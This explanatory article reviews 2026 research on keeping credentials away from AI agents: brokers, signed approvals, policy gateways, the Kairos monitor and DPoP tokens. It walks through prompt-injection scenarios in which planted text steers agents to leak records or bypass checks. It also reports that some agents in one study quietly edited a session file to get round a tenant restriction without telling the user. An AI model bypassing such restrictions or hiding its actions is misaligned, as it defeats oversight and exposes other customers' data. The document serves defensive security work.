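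### What Yu and colleagues prove

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has the four core properties against an attacker who controls the agent and the network. For the rules on authorization, they calculate the attacker's chance of making the custodian accept a forged or reused grant. It is at most

*N · ε(signature) + ε(hash) + q² / 2^λ*

where *N* is the number of registered passkeys, the two *ε* terms are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash, *q* is the number of requests, and *λ* is the length of *r* in bits. With a 128-bit *r* and a billion requests, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

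The proof assumes that the standard cryptography is sound and that Ana's device has a private, authenticated channel to the custodian. It also assumes that the custodian follows the protocol and that nobody reads its memory or alters its records while a grant is valid. Three further conditions concern the software around the protocol:

- The description includes every field that affects what GitHub does.
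- Ana's device shows her the whole description accurately.
- The custodian's request follows from the approved description, and the agent can't add anything important afterwards.

These conditions deserve more scrutiny than the cryptography, because a programmer has to meet them separately for each service. If a description omitted the commit, it would violate the first condition and the proof would no longer apply. Yu and colleagues leave a machine-checked analysis of the protocol to future work.

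They also prove protection against a stolen disk. Rotation forward secrecy requires more cooperation from the service. Changing the encryption keys accomplishes little if GitHub still accepts the old token, so somebody must create a new token there and revoke the old one.

SUDP alone can't keep secrets in the custodian's memory confidential. The custodian has to decrypt the token to use it, and code running inside the custodian can read it at that moment. The standard procedure decrypts the whole store before selecting one secret, so an attacker who broke into the custodian during the pull request could also get any database password stored there. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. This would keep out other software, but a flaw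 in the custodian's own code could still expose the secrets.

Yu and colleagues also compare SUDP with ten other approaches and credit none of them with as many of the seven properties as SUDP. They chose the properties and assigned the ratings themselves, using public documentation, and they caution that the comparison isn't a general security ranking. At least one rating seems harsh, because HashiCorp's pattern for agents gets no credit for rotation forward secrecy even though Vault creates a separate database password for each lease and deletes it when the lease ends.

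In the paper's benchmark, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call that otherwise took 0.45 milliseconds. The benchmark used software in place of the passkey, so the figure excludes the seconds or minutes Ana would need to read the request and respond.

### Checking each call without asking each time

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) avoids most of that delay by using rules to make the decision. When Ana writes to the agent, her software signs her name, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use random value and the time. A gateway on a separate machine verifies the signature. The agent must then attach the identifier of her latest message to every tool call.

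For each call, the gateway looks up Ana's role and checks whether that role may use the tool. It then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and applies a rate limit. If the call passes, the gateway can add the credential and forward the call. The agent can't read or change the policy.

Ana's signature covers her message but not the operation. If she writes "fix this customer's import", the gateway can confirm that she wrote it but not which pull request she meant. Text planted in the customer's file would take effect under her authority, limited only by the rules on roles, arguments and rates. Kodathala acknowledges this and also notes that several permitted calls can add up to a harmful result, and that an agent with its own built-in tools can bypass the gateway.

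Signed messages are more useful when a stranger in a shared channel pretends to be Ana. Kodathala tested this with nine reconstructed incidents. The full design blocked all nine, while rules that checked only arguments blocked four and missed the five that involved a false identity. A simplified version of Prakash's delegation tokens blocked none, but Kodathala points out that those tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine.

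He also tested 15 language models with eight attacks. The models that completed all eight tests refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached its tool. Kodathala concedes that this follows directly from a policy that denies those tools to anyone but the owner. The result is still useful because the gateway blocked the attacks whichever model the company used.

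His test with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, is closer to the customer's case, because the planted instructions took effect under the user's own authority. He ran 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack on each of two models. No attack succeeded even without a defense, although the models attempted some harmful calls. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls attempted while it was in place, using a list of known payees rather than the identity check. The same list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent. A list of approved repositories would likewise block the import agent the first time it had to fix something in a new one.

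### Approval fatigue

A person can recognize a legitimate new payee that isn't on a fixed list, but only if they are paying attention. Suppose Ana's team handles 40 complaints a day, and each requires five operations with a credential. If every operation needs its own approval, the team will see 200 requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate. The likely result is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

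Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which researchers replaced one prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than Ana would. Anthropic also published the study to support its alternative, an automated classifier that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, a per-operation design can't assume that a person will notice the one harmful request in a long series.

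Yu and colleagues list the burden of approval under realistic workloads as an open question. They don't test whether confirming with a passkey makes people more careful than clicking a button. To reduce confirmations, SUDP allows standing grants, which permit unlimited uses of an operation until the grant expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. But a standing grant to read customer records would let a hijacked agent read them repeatedly, and the custodian would have to keep the unlocking key available until the grant expired.

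People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and others wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

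People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which meant they still had to decide when the agent acted. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. The groups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish why the rule writers blocked less.

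Approving a whole plan may work better than approving each operation separately. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but they do seem to read it. SUDP can put several exact operations under one signature, so Ana could approve reading the record and fetching the file together. She would still have to approve the pull request later, because its contents depend on what the agent finds.

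Companies can also ask people to approve only the operations that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduces approval prompts by 84 percent. Automatic approval suits commands whose effects stay on the agent's machine, but it can't replace approval of a pull request, which takes effect at GitHub.

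### Requests that mislead the person who approves them

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. Planted text could make the agent propose a pull request titled "Add test data for imports", with real customers' records in the description. Ana's phone would show exactly what GitHub would receive, and her signature would be genuine. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves it.

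Technical requests are even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that didn't make the effect clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. SUDP has to avoid a similar problem with long requests. If Ana's phone showed only a hash of the description, her signature would still be tied to the right text, but she wouldn't know what she was approving.

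For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. They recommend showing the consequences of an action more clearly, including whether the user can undo it, and separating what an agent may do from what the user intended. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A tool that turned Ana's tenth approval into a standing grant would make this mistake.

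An approval screen can also show how a request relates to the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests such a screen with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions using four interfaces. One interface lists the agent's history by time, and another organizes the same facts around their combined consequence. In the customer's case, the second of these could connect the pull request to the customer records the agent had read a minute earlier.

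Software can supply facts that the agent's description leaves out. Anthropic's classifier checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted before the agent acts, although the company advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A custodian could make the same check and display "this repository is public" above the text on Ana's phone. That fact would come from GitHub's record of the repository, which the instructions in the customer's file can't change.

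## The objection that an agent without secrets can still misuse its permissions

Attackers steal keys to make calls that a service will accept. An attacker who can steer an agent doesn't need the key, because the agent makes the calls. If planted text makes the import agent copy other customers' records into a public pull request, an injecting proxy adds the GitHub token to that request as it does to any other. The request succeeds whether the token is a minute or a year old.

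Critics add that no credential shows why an agent makes a call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found that none of the common credential types, from static keys to workload identities and sender-constrained tokens, is sufficient by itself. An OAuth scope such as `email.send`, for example, lets an agent send email but doesn't specify the recipient or the task. On this view, replacing stored keys improves a company's credential checks, but a hijacked agent would still pass them.

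The claim that misuse of permissions causes most of the harm is unproven, because critics base it on how these attacks work rather than on incident counts. AWS still finds that attackers most often get in through exposed long-term credentials. But as companies remove those credentials, misuse will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. According to EPFL's summary, the compiler had permission to write there because it kept usage statistics in `(SYSX)STAT`. The same directory held the company's billing records,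 in `(SYSX)BILL`.

One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. A University of Texas lecture on *The Confused Deputy* traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer's right to write in the customer's own directory and the compiler's own right to write in SYSX. The system didn't record which of these applied to the debugging file.

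The right to write in SYSX belonged to the compiler itself, so the customer had no password to copy and stole nothing. An agent behind a broker is in much the same position as the compiler, which is why the critics find Hardy's story apt.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a customer with no right to the bills would have no capability for them. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach from the user's request through to the final call. Capabilities would also help less if an agent held several at once, because planted text can influence which one the agent uses.

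### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

Surapani and colleagues give a modern version of the story. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent's tool has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the caller, but it can't detect that the request came from an email rather than the user.

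This illustration is not experimental evidence, but it shows where the protection fails. The read-only restriction existed only in the user's words and the first agent's context, and no token or rule enforced it. A shorter token lifetime would not have stopped the payment, and neither would a broker that only added the credential. The payment would have failed if the sub-agent had received a token that could only read invoices, or if something outside both agents had compared the payment with the user's request.

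### Checking the values in each call

Agent frameworks could make such a comparison before they run a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether they do, based on the public source code of two frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. A framework may check that an account number has the right form, but an attacker's account number has the same form as a merchant's.

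To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic built LangChain tools for a simulated merchant. He replaced the model with a fixed call, `update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)`, so the test would run the same way every time. LangChain ran the tool, which redirected the merchant's payouts to the attacker. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding about Stripe comes only from reading the toolkit's code, and Stripe's remote server may make further checks.

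He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a policy check he wrote to run between the model and the tools. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on the operator's list, every restricted argument has an approved value, and any amount of money is a valid number below a ceiling. Tools that change something may also need an idempotency key, a label that stops the same payment from going through twice. ScopeGate refuses the call if any error occurs. The only approved account was `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refused the call and the tool never ran.

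| Source of the calls | Unauthorized calls | Allowed by ScopeGate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten attempts to evade the check | 48 | 0 |
| An attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal | 29 | 0 |
| A payment agent running Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | 10 | 0 |

These zeros are convincing only because an account that isn't on a fixed list can't pass, however persuasive the planted text is. The operator has to write the list from sources that the model can't influence, or an attacker could add an account to it. The code can also fail. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number" as an amount because the test for whether it exceeded the ceiling returned false.

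ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in one set of tests, but ten is too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate calls. A check that refused a quarter of them would still have about a 6 percent chance of allowing all ten. Kodathala's list of known payees made this kind of error when it blocked a legitimate first payment.

Some models propose such a call far more often than others. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark of 27 models, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9 percent. He wrote all the attacks himself and used only single-turn scenarios, so these rates may not carry over to other attacks. Even so, a company shouldn't depend on the model to refuse a payment.

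### Fixing the customer's identity outside the model

ScopeGate checks a value that the model has chosen. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Stochastic Deputy* that the model shouldn't choose certain values at all. They studied their own organization's hotel-management system, in which many hotels share a database. Each hotel is a tenant, a customer whose data the system must keep separate from other customers' data.

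Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker controls every tool call, including its arguments, but can't forge the identity provider's signatures, obtain the database credentials or run code on the server. A conventional tool, `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, is then unsafe because the attacker can choose any hotel that the user may access. They remove `hotel_id`, so the tool becomes `get_reservations(limit)`. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed token and restricts every query to those hotels.

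The filter has to cover every table in a query. In one relationship in the hotel database, 15.72 percent of rows linked one hotel's data to another hotel's record. A filter on bookings alone could therefore have let through the names and telephone numbers of another hotel's guests.

Baig and colleagues tested the change in 373 trials with eight model configurations. A separate server held the only database credentials. The user could access data for three hotels but was working on one. In 41 trials, the tool had a `hotel_id` argument and a message in the user's name asked for another hotel's figures for a comparison. Agents tried to get the figures in 26 of these trials, and the server returned them every time. This is weak evidence of misuse, though, because the user had a right to the data and appeared to be asking for it.

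The trials with planted instructions support the critics better. Some messages were disguised as system directives, and others hid an instruction in a guest's note, like the text in the customer's uploaded file. The two kinds of attack exposed another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials. Those using guest notes succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, all with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No database credential left the server in any of these trials.

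Without the `hotel_id` argument, no call that named another hotel succeeded. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the comparison request, the agent got around the restriction. The test harness kept the session's hotel in an ordinary file, and these agents used a shell to change the file or create another, without telling the user. The proposed design prevents this by putting the hotels in a signed token, which an agent can't forge. The organization's deployed server rejected all seven kinds of missing or invalid credentials the researchers tried, but they didn't test whether it accepts a valid one.

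The formal guarantee has an important limit. For a user *p* and any sequence of calls *σ*, it states that

*Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)*

where *E(p)* is the set of tenants that the user's credential covers. In words, the agent can read data only from those tenants. If the credential covers three hotels, the guarantee doesn't prevent an agent from reading the wrong one of the three. To prevent that, the company has to issue a credential for the one hotel involved in the task.

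This approach suits the customer's case well because the ticket system records who complained. It could put that customer's number in a signed token, and the agent's tool could take the number from the token instead of accepting it as an argument. Planted text could then no longer make the agent retrieve anyone else's record. But the approach works only for values known before the agent starts, which excludes the text of the pull request.

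### Kairos separates isolation from authorization

Kairos, a monitor for agents, doesn't require the company to redesign each tool. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run the agent in a small virtual machine and put the monitor outside it. They distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means that nothing the agent does takes effect outside the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, and authorization is the decision about what to release. They claim to guarantee only confinement, assuming the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, and they measure how often authorization goes wrong.

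The monitor sees changes to the working files and requests to the network, whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent has written. For each one, it applies the operator's policy:

1. If a rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source, and the destination may receive the data, the monitor releases it.
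3. Otherwise the monitor defers the decision.

Deferring is useful because an attack may look harmless at first. In one example, a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks. Kairos lets the agent continue with a temporary copy of its files. The hook then tries to send out a private key, but the policy blocks the request. A separate decision-maker reviews what happened and discards the hook. This decision-maker can be a person, but in the tests it was another language model.

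| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed: no defense | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed: no defense | With Kairos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, with an attacker that adapts | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

On AgentDojo, Hempel and colleagues also tried a strict version of Kairos that refused everything the fixed policy couldn't settle. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, and the deferred decisions let the agent do useful work. When an agent is under attack, however, it completes fewer tasks with deferral. On AgentDyn, it completed 37.1 percent of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without.

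The benchmarks use simulated tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. Their results therefore measure authorization but not confinement. They ran each configuration once and took the undefended results for AgentDyn and AutoDojo from earlier publications. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo involved tasks in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Support work often includes such tasks, since Ana may ask the agent to do what the customer's message requests.

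Kairos also leaves the agent's own credentials inside the virtual machine and doesn't monitor access to them there. It would hold a request that sent a key to an address the policy doesn't name, but it doesn't replace keeping the key outside the virtual machine.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of brokers concede much of the objection, as the Corvic researchers did in their threat scores. But they can reply that, unlike a thief with the token, an attacker who only steers the agent is limited to the agent's tools and the broker's rules, and loses access when the session ends.

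That limit applies only to access. Ending the session doesn't reverse a payment or make published customer records private again. The attacker can also submit another complaint tomorrow, which will start a new session with the same standing permissions.

A better reply is that a policy check works only if the agent can't avoid it. Mellafe Zuvic makes this a condition of ScopeGate's protection. If the agent has a shell and the payment key is in an environment variable, planted text can make it write a script that calls the payment service directly, bypassing ScopeGate. The 12 agents that changed their session's hotel show that some models will look for such a route without being attacked. Keeping the credential in a broker blocks this route, because a direct call would have no valid credential.

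The broker is also a natural place for the check. Mellafe Zuvic lists a proxy beside the agent and a central gateway among the places where ScopeGate can run. According to Surapani and colleagues, checks in these positions, nearer the service, are harder to bypass than checks near the model, but they have less information about the task and may have no record of what the user requested. A broker can detect that a request would open a pull request in `acme/importer`, but it can't determine whether the idea came from Ana or from the customer's file unless other software supplies that information.

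The critics are therefore right that permissions need work, but wrong if they conclude that companies can leave the credentials where they are.

### Harmful content in a permitted call

Part of the objection holds even with good rules. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action can be legitimate or harmful depending on who requested it and why. Deleting a file, for example, may be routine cleanup or sabotage. Telling these apart requires knowing which text led the model to act, where that text came from, and whether the action serves the user's purpose. The paper defines functions that would supply this information, but presents them as theoretical requirements because software can only infer such facts from the model's behaviour.

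Rules about recipients and destinations leave the content mostly unchecked. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email tool sending a message that contains customer data from a different task. Every argument has the right type, and the recipient may be approved. CapSeal's limits on the form of a request have the same gap, and SUDP relies on a person to notice problems in the text.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted calls. An agent may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, but not to do one after the other. An assistant with access to a calendar, location data and contacts may work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Hempel and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks don't include attacks built from individually legitimate steps, so Kairos's low attack rates don't cover them.

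Kairos offers some protection against leaks. If the policy marks customer records as sensitive and doesn't clear GitHub to receive them, the monitor will defer a pull request that contains text from those records. The monitor may miss the text if the agent encodes or rewrites it first. Hempel and colleagues exclude such deliberate disguise from the attacks that authorization must handle.

However, harmful content doesn't have to contain a secret. Text in the customer's file could lead the import agent to write a fix that solves the reported problem but also removes a safety check on uploaded files. The pull request would go to the right repository, from the approved agent, with no customer data in it. A broker would have no reason to block it, so the company would depend on the developer reviewing the code to notice the missing check.

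## Whether the agent should hold even a short-lived token

Supporters of brokers agree that an agent shouldn't hold a lasting key, but they disagree about temporary ones. Some would give the agent a token that expires within minutes, while others would give it no credential that the target service accepts. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, includes both options in one design and prefers the first. CB4A is an individual Internet-Draft dated 29 March 2026 and was due to expire on 30 September. Hartman had published no second version by late August. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, calls CB4A the closest design to his own, though his draft is a rival to it rather than a successor.

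### A broker in two parts

CB4A divides the broker into a policy decision point, which decides whether an agent may have access, and a credential delivery point, which provides that access but makes no decisions. The decision point never handles credentials, so an attacker who broke into it could approve requests but wouldn't find the GitHub token there.

To open the customer's pull request, the import agent would submit a signed form that Hartman calls a task request envelope. Its main fields might be these:

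```json
{
  "target": {
    "service": "github",
    "action": "pulls.create",
    "resource": "acme/importer",
    "scope": ["pull_requests:write"]
  },
  "justification": {
    "description": "Fix the failed import in ticket 4812"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60
}
```

1. Decision. The decision point verifies the agent's SPIFFE identity. It compares the service, action and scope with the company's policy, and the request with the agent's past behaviour. It can approve a narrower scope than the agent requested.
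2. Approval. Low-risk requests pass automatically. A moderate-risk request goes to a person, and the broker denies it if nobody answers within five minutes. For a destructive action, the approver must also confirm with a passkey or security key.
3. Delivery. The decision point signs its approval. The delivery point takes the lasting credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, erases the lasting credential from its memory and gives the token to the agent.
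4. Expiry. The agent can't renew the token. If it needs more time, it has to prove its identity and apply again.

The decision point must ignore the agent's justification, which exists only for later investigations. This is sensible because planted text can make an agent write any reason. Hartman concludes that false justifications pose no remaining risk if developers follow the specification. But the approval screen shows the justification to the person who decides on moderate-risk requests, so a persuasive lie could still influence that decision.

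### Proxying, minting and lending

Hartman describes three ways for the broker to use the credential in the vault. One is proxying, in which the broker acts as an injecting proxy, as described earlier.

In minting, the broker uses the lasting credential to obtain a temporary one, which the agent then uses to call the service directly. For GitHub, the broker can use a GitHub App's private key to get a token for one repository. On AWS, it can request temporary credentials for a role.

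In lending, the broker hands over the real key and schedules its revocation for the end of the task. Hartman reserves this option for old services that support nothing better, and warns that the key stays valid indefinitely if revocation fails. Lending also requires a new key for each task. If the service lets software create and delete keys, the broker can automate this, much as a vault does with dynamic secrets. Otherwise, an administrator has to create a new key by hand after every complaint, and few companies would keep doing that.

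### Why Hartman prefers minting and Posta prefers proxying

Hartman recommends minting short-lived tokens wherever the service supports it. The broker handles one short exchange, and the agent's later calls don't pass through it, so a busy agent can't overload it. The large cloud platforms already issue temporary credentials at great scale. A proxy adds a network hop to every call, and its developers must support the request format of every service it covers.

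*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) calls this preference "backward" for most companies. Posta works on agentgateway, a proxy of this kind with a commercial version, so he has an interest in the answer. He mainly argues that a minted token is still a reusable secret inside a system that may follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

Posta also argues that a broker often can't mint the token a task needs. Suppose the pull request should appear under Ana's GitHub account. The company's identity provider can't issue a GitHub token for Ana, because GitHub requires her consent in a browser. In Posta's design, the first call fails and returns a web address where Ana can give consent. The gateway then stores the resulting tokens under her identity and adds the access token to her agent's later calls. A newer method lets the identity provider arrange access without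 a consent screen, but Posta points out that the gateway still has to store the token it receives.

This objection doesn't apply if the agent can act under its own name. A GitHub App, for example, can get a temporary token without Ana. Posta's gateway also combines the two methods. Where a service supports token exchange, the gateway obtains a temporary token and adds it to the outgoing request. The main dispute is therefore whether the agent or the broker should hold the temporary token.

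*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft that defines AIMS, requires in its July version that the agent's software hold its own credentials, preferably short-lived, and that the language model have no access to them. Its authors include engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta. This separation works when the software makes the calls through fixed tools. It is much harder for a coding agent, because a shell command that the model writes can usually read whatever the agent's software can read.

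### What a two-minute task leaves behind

Suppose the import agent finishes its work in two minutes with a token that lasts an hour. For the remaining 58 minutes the agent has no use for the token, but a thief does. The exposure after the task is

*time left = lifetime − task time*

and the number of calls a thief or a hijacked agent can make is the time left multiplied by the rate of calls.

Platforms limit how short a token's lifetime can be. AWS issues temporary credentials for a role for at least 15 minutes, and for an hour by default. Google Cloud's *Token types* gives a range of 5 minutes to 12 hours for the access tokens of service accounts, which are accounts for programs. The default is one hour, and a company has to change its policy to allow more, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for issuing these tokens. The table assumes one call every five seconds if the model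 chooses each call, and ten calls per second if the agent runs a script.

| Token | Lifetime | Left after the task | Calls chosen by the model | Calls by a script |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google maximum | 12 hours | 718 minutes | 8,616 | 430,800 |
| AWS and Google default; GitHub App token | 60 minutes | 58 minutes | 696 | 34,800 |
| AWS minimum | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 156 | 7,800 |
| Google minimum | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 36 | 1,800 |

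Shortening the token's lifetime from the default to Google's minimum is easy and removes about 95 percent of the exposure. But a script could still read 1,800 customer records in the remaining three minutes if each call returns one record. A thief who copies the token at the start of the task can also use it during the two minutes the agent is working.

Hartman's sample request specifies a token lifetime of 60 seconds. A company's own authorization server can issue such a token, but AWS and Google can't, and a GitHub App token lasts an hour. The broker can't give these tokens a shorter lifetime than the platform allows.

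The broker can reduce what short-lived credentials permit. If it attaches an AWS session policy that covers only the customer's file, a thief could make 7,800 calls in 13 minutes and still get only that file. For a task like this, narrowing the credentials' permissions limits the damage from theft more than shortening their lifetime does.

### How DPoP ties a token to a key

To guard against theft during the remaining minutes, Hartman uses a sender-constrained token, which is tied to the caller's private key. He does this with DPoP, an internet standard that Fett, Campbell and colleagues specified in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. Suppose the import agent needs a token for the company's own records service.

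1. Key pair. The agent generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. Token request. The agent asks the authorization server for a token. It attaches a proof, which is a short text that contains the public key and carries a signature made with the private one.
3. Binding. The server verifies the signature and issues a token that contains a hash of the public key.
4. Call. For every request to the records service, the agent writes and signs a new proof, and sends it along with the token.
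5. Check. The records service verifies the signature and confirms that the key in the proof is the one named in the token. It also compares the proof with the request it has received. If anything fails to match, it refuses the request.

The main fields of a proof for reading one customer's record would be these:

```json
{
  "jti": "e7c1-4812-a9",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://records.acme.example/customers/4812",
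  "iat": 1791360010,
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The method (`htm`) and address (`htu`) tie the proof to one kind of request, and `ath` ties it to one token. The creation time (`iat`) lets the service reject old proofs, and the unique identifier (`jti`) lets it reject any it has already received.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it, because each call needs a new signature and the private key isn't in the log. If the log also contains a proof, the thief can at most repeat a `GET` request to the same address until the proof expires, which should happen within seconds or minutes. A service that records every `jti` would reject even that request, but Fett and colleagues note that keeping such a record isn't always feasible when several servers use the same address without shared memory.

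The proof doesn't cover the request's body, its other headers or any part of the address after a question mark. If the records service used addresses such as `/customers?id=4812`, the proof wouldn't identify the customer. For a pull request, it wouldn't cover the title or the text. DPoP therefore can't replace SUDP's approval of an exact operation.

### Why a hijacked agent can still use the token

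DPoP shows that the caller can sign with the right key, which a hijacked agent can also do. If planted text makes the import agent request another customer's record, the agent's software signs a proof for that request as it would for any other, so the records service receives a valid token and a valid proof.

If the agent keeps its private key in a file or in memory that its own commands can read, an attacker can also copy both the key and the token and use them from another computer. Hartman identifies this as the risk that remains after DPoP. A security chip can prevent the copying by signing without releasing the key. However, Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who runs code in the client can still request new signatures while the client is online and use the resulting proofs on another device.

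Such an attacker can also prepare proofs for later use by giving them future dates. Fett and colleagues use the example of a bank employee who signs proofs at work and takes them home. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. Without this check, the prepared proofs work until the access token expires, which is another reason to keep the token short-lived.

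DPoP works only if the authorization server issues the token with the key's hash in it and the service checks the proof on every call. Fett and colleagues expect that a service that doesn't support DPoP would accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, which would remove the protection. Posta writes that GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of tokens for online business software involve no such check, though he cites no survey. He concedes that minting would work if every service did check.

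When a service doesn't support DPoP, Hartman has the agent send its request and proof to the broker, which checks the proof and adds the real credential. If Posta is right about how few services check DPoP proofs, a company that follows this rule would proxy most of its calls, despite Hartman's preference for minting. But CB4A adds DPoP only at the second of its three levels, so a company that stops at the basic version would give its agents minted tokens without this protection.

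Sweeney starts from a proxy and uses DPoP for a different purpose. The agent receives a private key and a token that works only at the broker, and it must sign each request it sends there. The token's recommended lifetime is 15 minutes. Only the broker has to check the proof, so GitHub doesn't need to support DPoP. Sweeney writes that this leaves a compromised agent with nothing to exfiltrate. That is true of the GitHub token, but an attacker could extract the broker token and its key and use them at the broker until they expire.

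### Why revocation lags

A company that detects a hijacked agent will want to cancel its token before it expires, but services may keep accepting the token after it is cancelled. Some services check a signed token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. Others check with the authorization server that the token is still active, but cache the result for a while to avoid a request on every call.

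Suppose the records service remembers answers for five minutes and last asked at 10:00. If an administrator revokes the token at 10:01, the service will accept it until 10:05. A script making ten calls a second could make 2,400 calls in those four minutes. A network failure can add to the delay if it stops news of the revocation from reaching the service. In the worst case, a stolen token keeps working for

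*min(time until expiry, time until the service learns of the revocation)*

This explains why Hartman relies mainly on very short token lifetimes. He accepts that some delay is unavoidable when an agent holds a minted token and the service caches its decisions. The delay can be brief. According to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), a blog post on Google Cloud, a revoked user token typically stops working within a few seconds.

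Google Cloud lists service account access tokens as not revocable. Hartman writes that the broker can revoke an active token immediately if it detects something unusual, but his methods of minting include the Google call that creates these tokens. The broker could stop issuing new ones but would have to wait for existing ones to expire.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security notices. A service that receives a notice of revocation must stop using its cached decisions, but it may keep using them until the notice arrives. They also present short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation, which is reasonable for a five-minute token but less so for one that lasts 12 hours.

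A proxy shortens the delay because it can refuse the agent's next request without involving GitHub. Sweeney's draft requires the broker to cancel a token within one second, and any tokens that other agents derived from it within five. These are draft requirements, not measurements. Proxies can also cache their instructions, which adds delay. By default, Infisical's proxies take up to 60 seconds to detect that an administrator has ended a session, which is enough time for 600 calls at ten a second.

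### Comparing the three methods

| | Proxying | Minting | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | An extra hop on every call | One exchange for each token | None, in Hartman's rating |
| Compatible services | Any whose requests the proxy can handle | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any, but the broker must be able to revoke the key |
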